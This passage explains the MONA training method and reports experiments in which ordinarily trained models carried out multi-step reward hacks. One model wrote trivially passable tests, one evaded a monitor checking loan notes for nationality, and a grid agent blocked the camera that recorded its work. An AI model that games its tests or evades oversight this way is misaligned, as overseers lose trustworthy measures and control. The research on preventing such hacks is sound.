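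MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks. If an early step is useful only because it sets up a later hack, the policy gains nothing from that step unless the overseer approves of it. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a causal model of training, that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state and rewards but, unlike an ordinary agent, not later ones.

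They tested MONA in three settings.

- **Programming:** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program for the tests to check.
- **Loan applications:** The same type of model wrote notes on an application and then made a decision, while a monitor checked the notes for references to the applicant's nationality.
- **A grid with a camera:** An agent earned points for moving a block, and could earn them twice by blocking the camera that recorded its work.

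Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a multi-step hack in all three tasks, and MONA did not. In the programming task, the reward for tests depended on their validity and correctness, but not their coverage. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better, held-out tests. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. In the loan task, the ordinarily trained model learned to evade the monitor.

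Farquhar and colleagues also report that MONA can work with fairly noisy approval, and that multi-step hacking can return if approval depends on outcomes. The evidence comes from small, artificial settings. Both language model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers chose all three settings to make a particular kind of hack possible.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. A policy can still earn approval for an action that looks better than it is, and a MONA overseer would find the hidden hackers in the selection example just as hard to catch if their hack took one action. The method may also reject good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. They think the risks MONA addresses are still limited, so they don't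 recommend it for current systems, but they want developers to study it before building systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

An evolutionary method can't get MONA's protection just by using its rewards. Suppose the programming model can earn the following amounts.

| Choice of tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

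A MONA learner compares only the rewards for the tests when it decides which tests to write, so it learns to write thorough ones. An evolutionary method adds up the rewards for both steps, so it favours the policy that writes trivial tests. That policy loses reward on the first step but gains more on the second, which is the trade-off MONA is supposed to prevent.

To keep the protection, an evolutionary method would have to score single steps. The designer could collect situations from the parent's episodes, give every variant the same ones, and score only the next action in each. No variant would then gain from a situation that its own earlier action had created. But an overseer would have to judge every variant in every situation, which means 6,000 judgements per update with 30 variants and 200 situations. The method would also lose one of the main attractions of ES, learning from the final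 result alone.
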